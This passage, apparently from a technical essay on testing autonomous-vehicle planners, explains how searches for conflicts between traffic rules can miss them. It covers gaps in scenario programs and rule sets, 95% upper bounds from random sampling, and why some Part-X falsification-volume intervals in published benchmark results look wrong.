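However many runs it makes, the search finds nothing with the cautious planner, because that planner avoids the situations in which the rules conflict. The rules still conflict, and a later version of the planner with a shorter following distance could reach those situations. To find the conflict, the tester should start the scenario when the stopped car appears, with the ego vehicle's speed and gap as parameters. In general, the tester can plot the states that the ego vehicle reached and look for combinations of speed and gap that never occurred.

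A poor planner causes the opposite problem, because its needless violations can far outnumber the forced conflicts. Suppose 1% of scenarios are forced conflicts and the planner needlessly breaks a rule in 96% of the others. About 960 of 1,000 runs then contain a violation, but only ten of these are forced conflicts. If the planner needlessly breaks a rule in only 5% of the others, about 60 runs contain a violation, and one in six of these is a forced conflict. The counterexample ratios in the ScenicRules tests, from 77% to 99%, are closer to the first case.

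Such a planner also makes samplers that learn from violations less effective. If nearly every run breaks a rule, the sampler gives every part of the search space about the same credit and behaves much like a random one. A tester can recognise this from violation rates that are high and similar in all buckets. The conflict margin doesn't depend on the planner, so computing it for a random selection of scenarios, including ones where the planner did well, guards against both problems.

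### Conflicts outside the scenario program and the rules

A search can only combine the road users, manoeuvres and ranges that its scenario program contains. The ScenicRules generator includes only cars and pedestrians, and the pedestrians either cross the street or walk along the sidewalk. It cannot produce a scooter rider falling from a bike lane, which is the first example Chang and colleagues use to introduce their benchmark. Their second example is a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A search could find that conflict between comfort and keeping to the correct side only if the scenario included a puddle and the rule set included a comfort rule.

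The search also misses conflicts with rules that are not in its rule set. Chang and colleagues say that their 19 rules are not exhaustive. For example, none of the rules requires the ego vehicle to make way for an ambulance, so a search with these rules would not report a conflict between that duty and a red light, even if every scenario included an ambulance.

No optimiser or statistical method can correct for this, but the engineer can use incidents from other sources to estimate the size of the problem. The engineer can take collision reports that were not used to write the scenarios and try to reproduce each collision in the existing program. If 15 out of 50 need a road user or manoeuvre that the program lacks, the program is clearly too narrow. People's objections to simulated drives can also reveal missing rules. If most viewers dislike a drive that broke no rule, they are probably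 applying a rule that nobody has written down.

### What an empty search supports

If a search finds no conflict, the strength of the conclusion depends on how it chose its scenarios. Random sampling gives the simplest one. If conflicts made up a share p of the search space, n random runs would all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit at 95% confidence:

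p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

After 30 runs without a conflict, the 95% upper confidence limit on the conflict rate is 9.5%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. Showing that conflicts occur in fewer than one in a million scenarios would take about three million runs without a conflict, or almost two years on one simulator at 20 seconds per run.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and drawn from the same distribution. Runs of a guided search do not meet these conditions, because the optimiser chooses each one using the results of earlier ones. The calculation also assumes that the search recognises every conflict it samples. If the search wrongly discards one conflict in five because the inner search failed to find a way to obey one of the rules on its own, the limit rises from 0.3% to almost 0.4%.

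The limit also applies only to the sampled distribution. Sampling speeds and gaps uniformly does not reflect how often they occur on the road, so a conflict that covers 0.3% of the ranges could be much rarer or much more common in traffic. A low limit does not rule out conflicts either. The 15,000 random runs on CC4 gave an upper limit of 0.02% on the share of violating inputs, which may well be correct even though other tools found violations.

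Part-X aims to give a statistical answer from a guided search. Pedrielli and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Part-X starts with the whole search space, which must be a box with a fixed range for each parameter, and cuts it into smaller boxes.
2. It runs simulations in each box, partly spread out and partly where it expects low robustness, and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model of the kind used in Bayesian optimisation, to the results.
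3. It estimates how low and how high the robustness could plausibly be in the box. If even the low estimate is positive, it classifies the box as satisfying the rule. If even the high estimate is negative, it classifies the box as violating it.
4. It cuts the undecided boxes again and repeats the process. Classified boxes still receive some samples, and Part-X reopens them if the new results disagree.
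5. It stops when the simulations run out, or when every box is either classified or too small to cut.

The falsification volume is the share of the search space that violates the rule. An engineer can estimate the share of forced conflicts by replacing the robustness with the largest of three numbers: the conflict margin, the negative of the best achievable robustness for rule A, and the same for rule B. This value is negative only if the rules conflict and each can be satisfied alone with positive robustness.

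The method assumes that the same parameters always produce the same run, that the score is continuous apart from jumps between regions, and that the Gaussian process fits the score well within each box. Flat scores are a particular danger because the fitted model has no uncertainty left when every sample in a box has the same score. Part-X can then classify the whole box as satisfying the rule even if a narrow conflict lies between the samples.

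Searching over more parameters also takes more simulations. Cutting each of seven parameters in two produces 128 boxes. With at least 20 new simulations in each box, this takes at least 2,560 simulations, more than the 2,000 that Part-X had in the competition.

Khandait and colleagues publish 95% intervals from Part-X but decline to analyse them in depth. Random sampling in the same fixed input format provides a check, because the number of runs it needed per violation gives a rough estimate of the violating share:

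| Requirement | Share according to random sampling | Part-X interval | Part-X trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed below 120 for 20 s | No violation in 15,000 runs | 0 to 0.06% | 10 of 10 |
| AT54: stay in fourth gear for 2.5 s | 2.1% | 0 to 7.7% | 10 of 10 |
| AT52: stay in second gear for 2.5 s | 1.3% | 0 to 0 | 10 of 10 |
| AT6a: speed below 35 for 4 s if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm | 0.6% | 5.8% to 19.4% | 10 of 10 |
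| CC4: repeated gaps of 8 between the last two cars | No violation in 15,000 runs | 0 to 0 | 0 of 10 |

The first two intervals are plausible. The interval for AT52 is wrong, since Part-X itself found a violation in every trial. The error probably arises because the volume includes only boxes classified as violating, which leaves out scattered violations in undecided boxes. The interval for AT6a is about ten times too high, but the reason is less clear. The interval for CC4 would be dangerous to rely on, because it suggests that there are no violations, although two other tools each found some in eight of ten trials.

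For now, random sampling is therefore the safer basis for claims about conflicts that a search missed. An engineer can use most of the simulations for a guided search and reserve 1,000 for a separate random sample. If that sample contains no conflict, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of the scenarios in these ranges force a conflict between these rules for this vehicle model.
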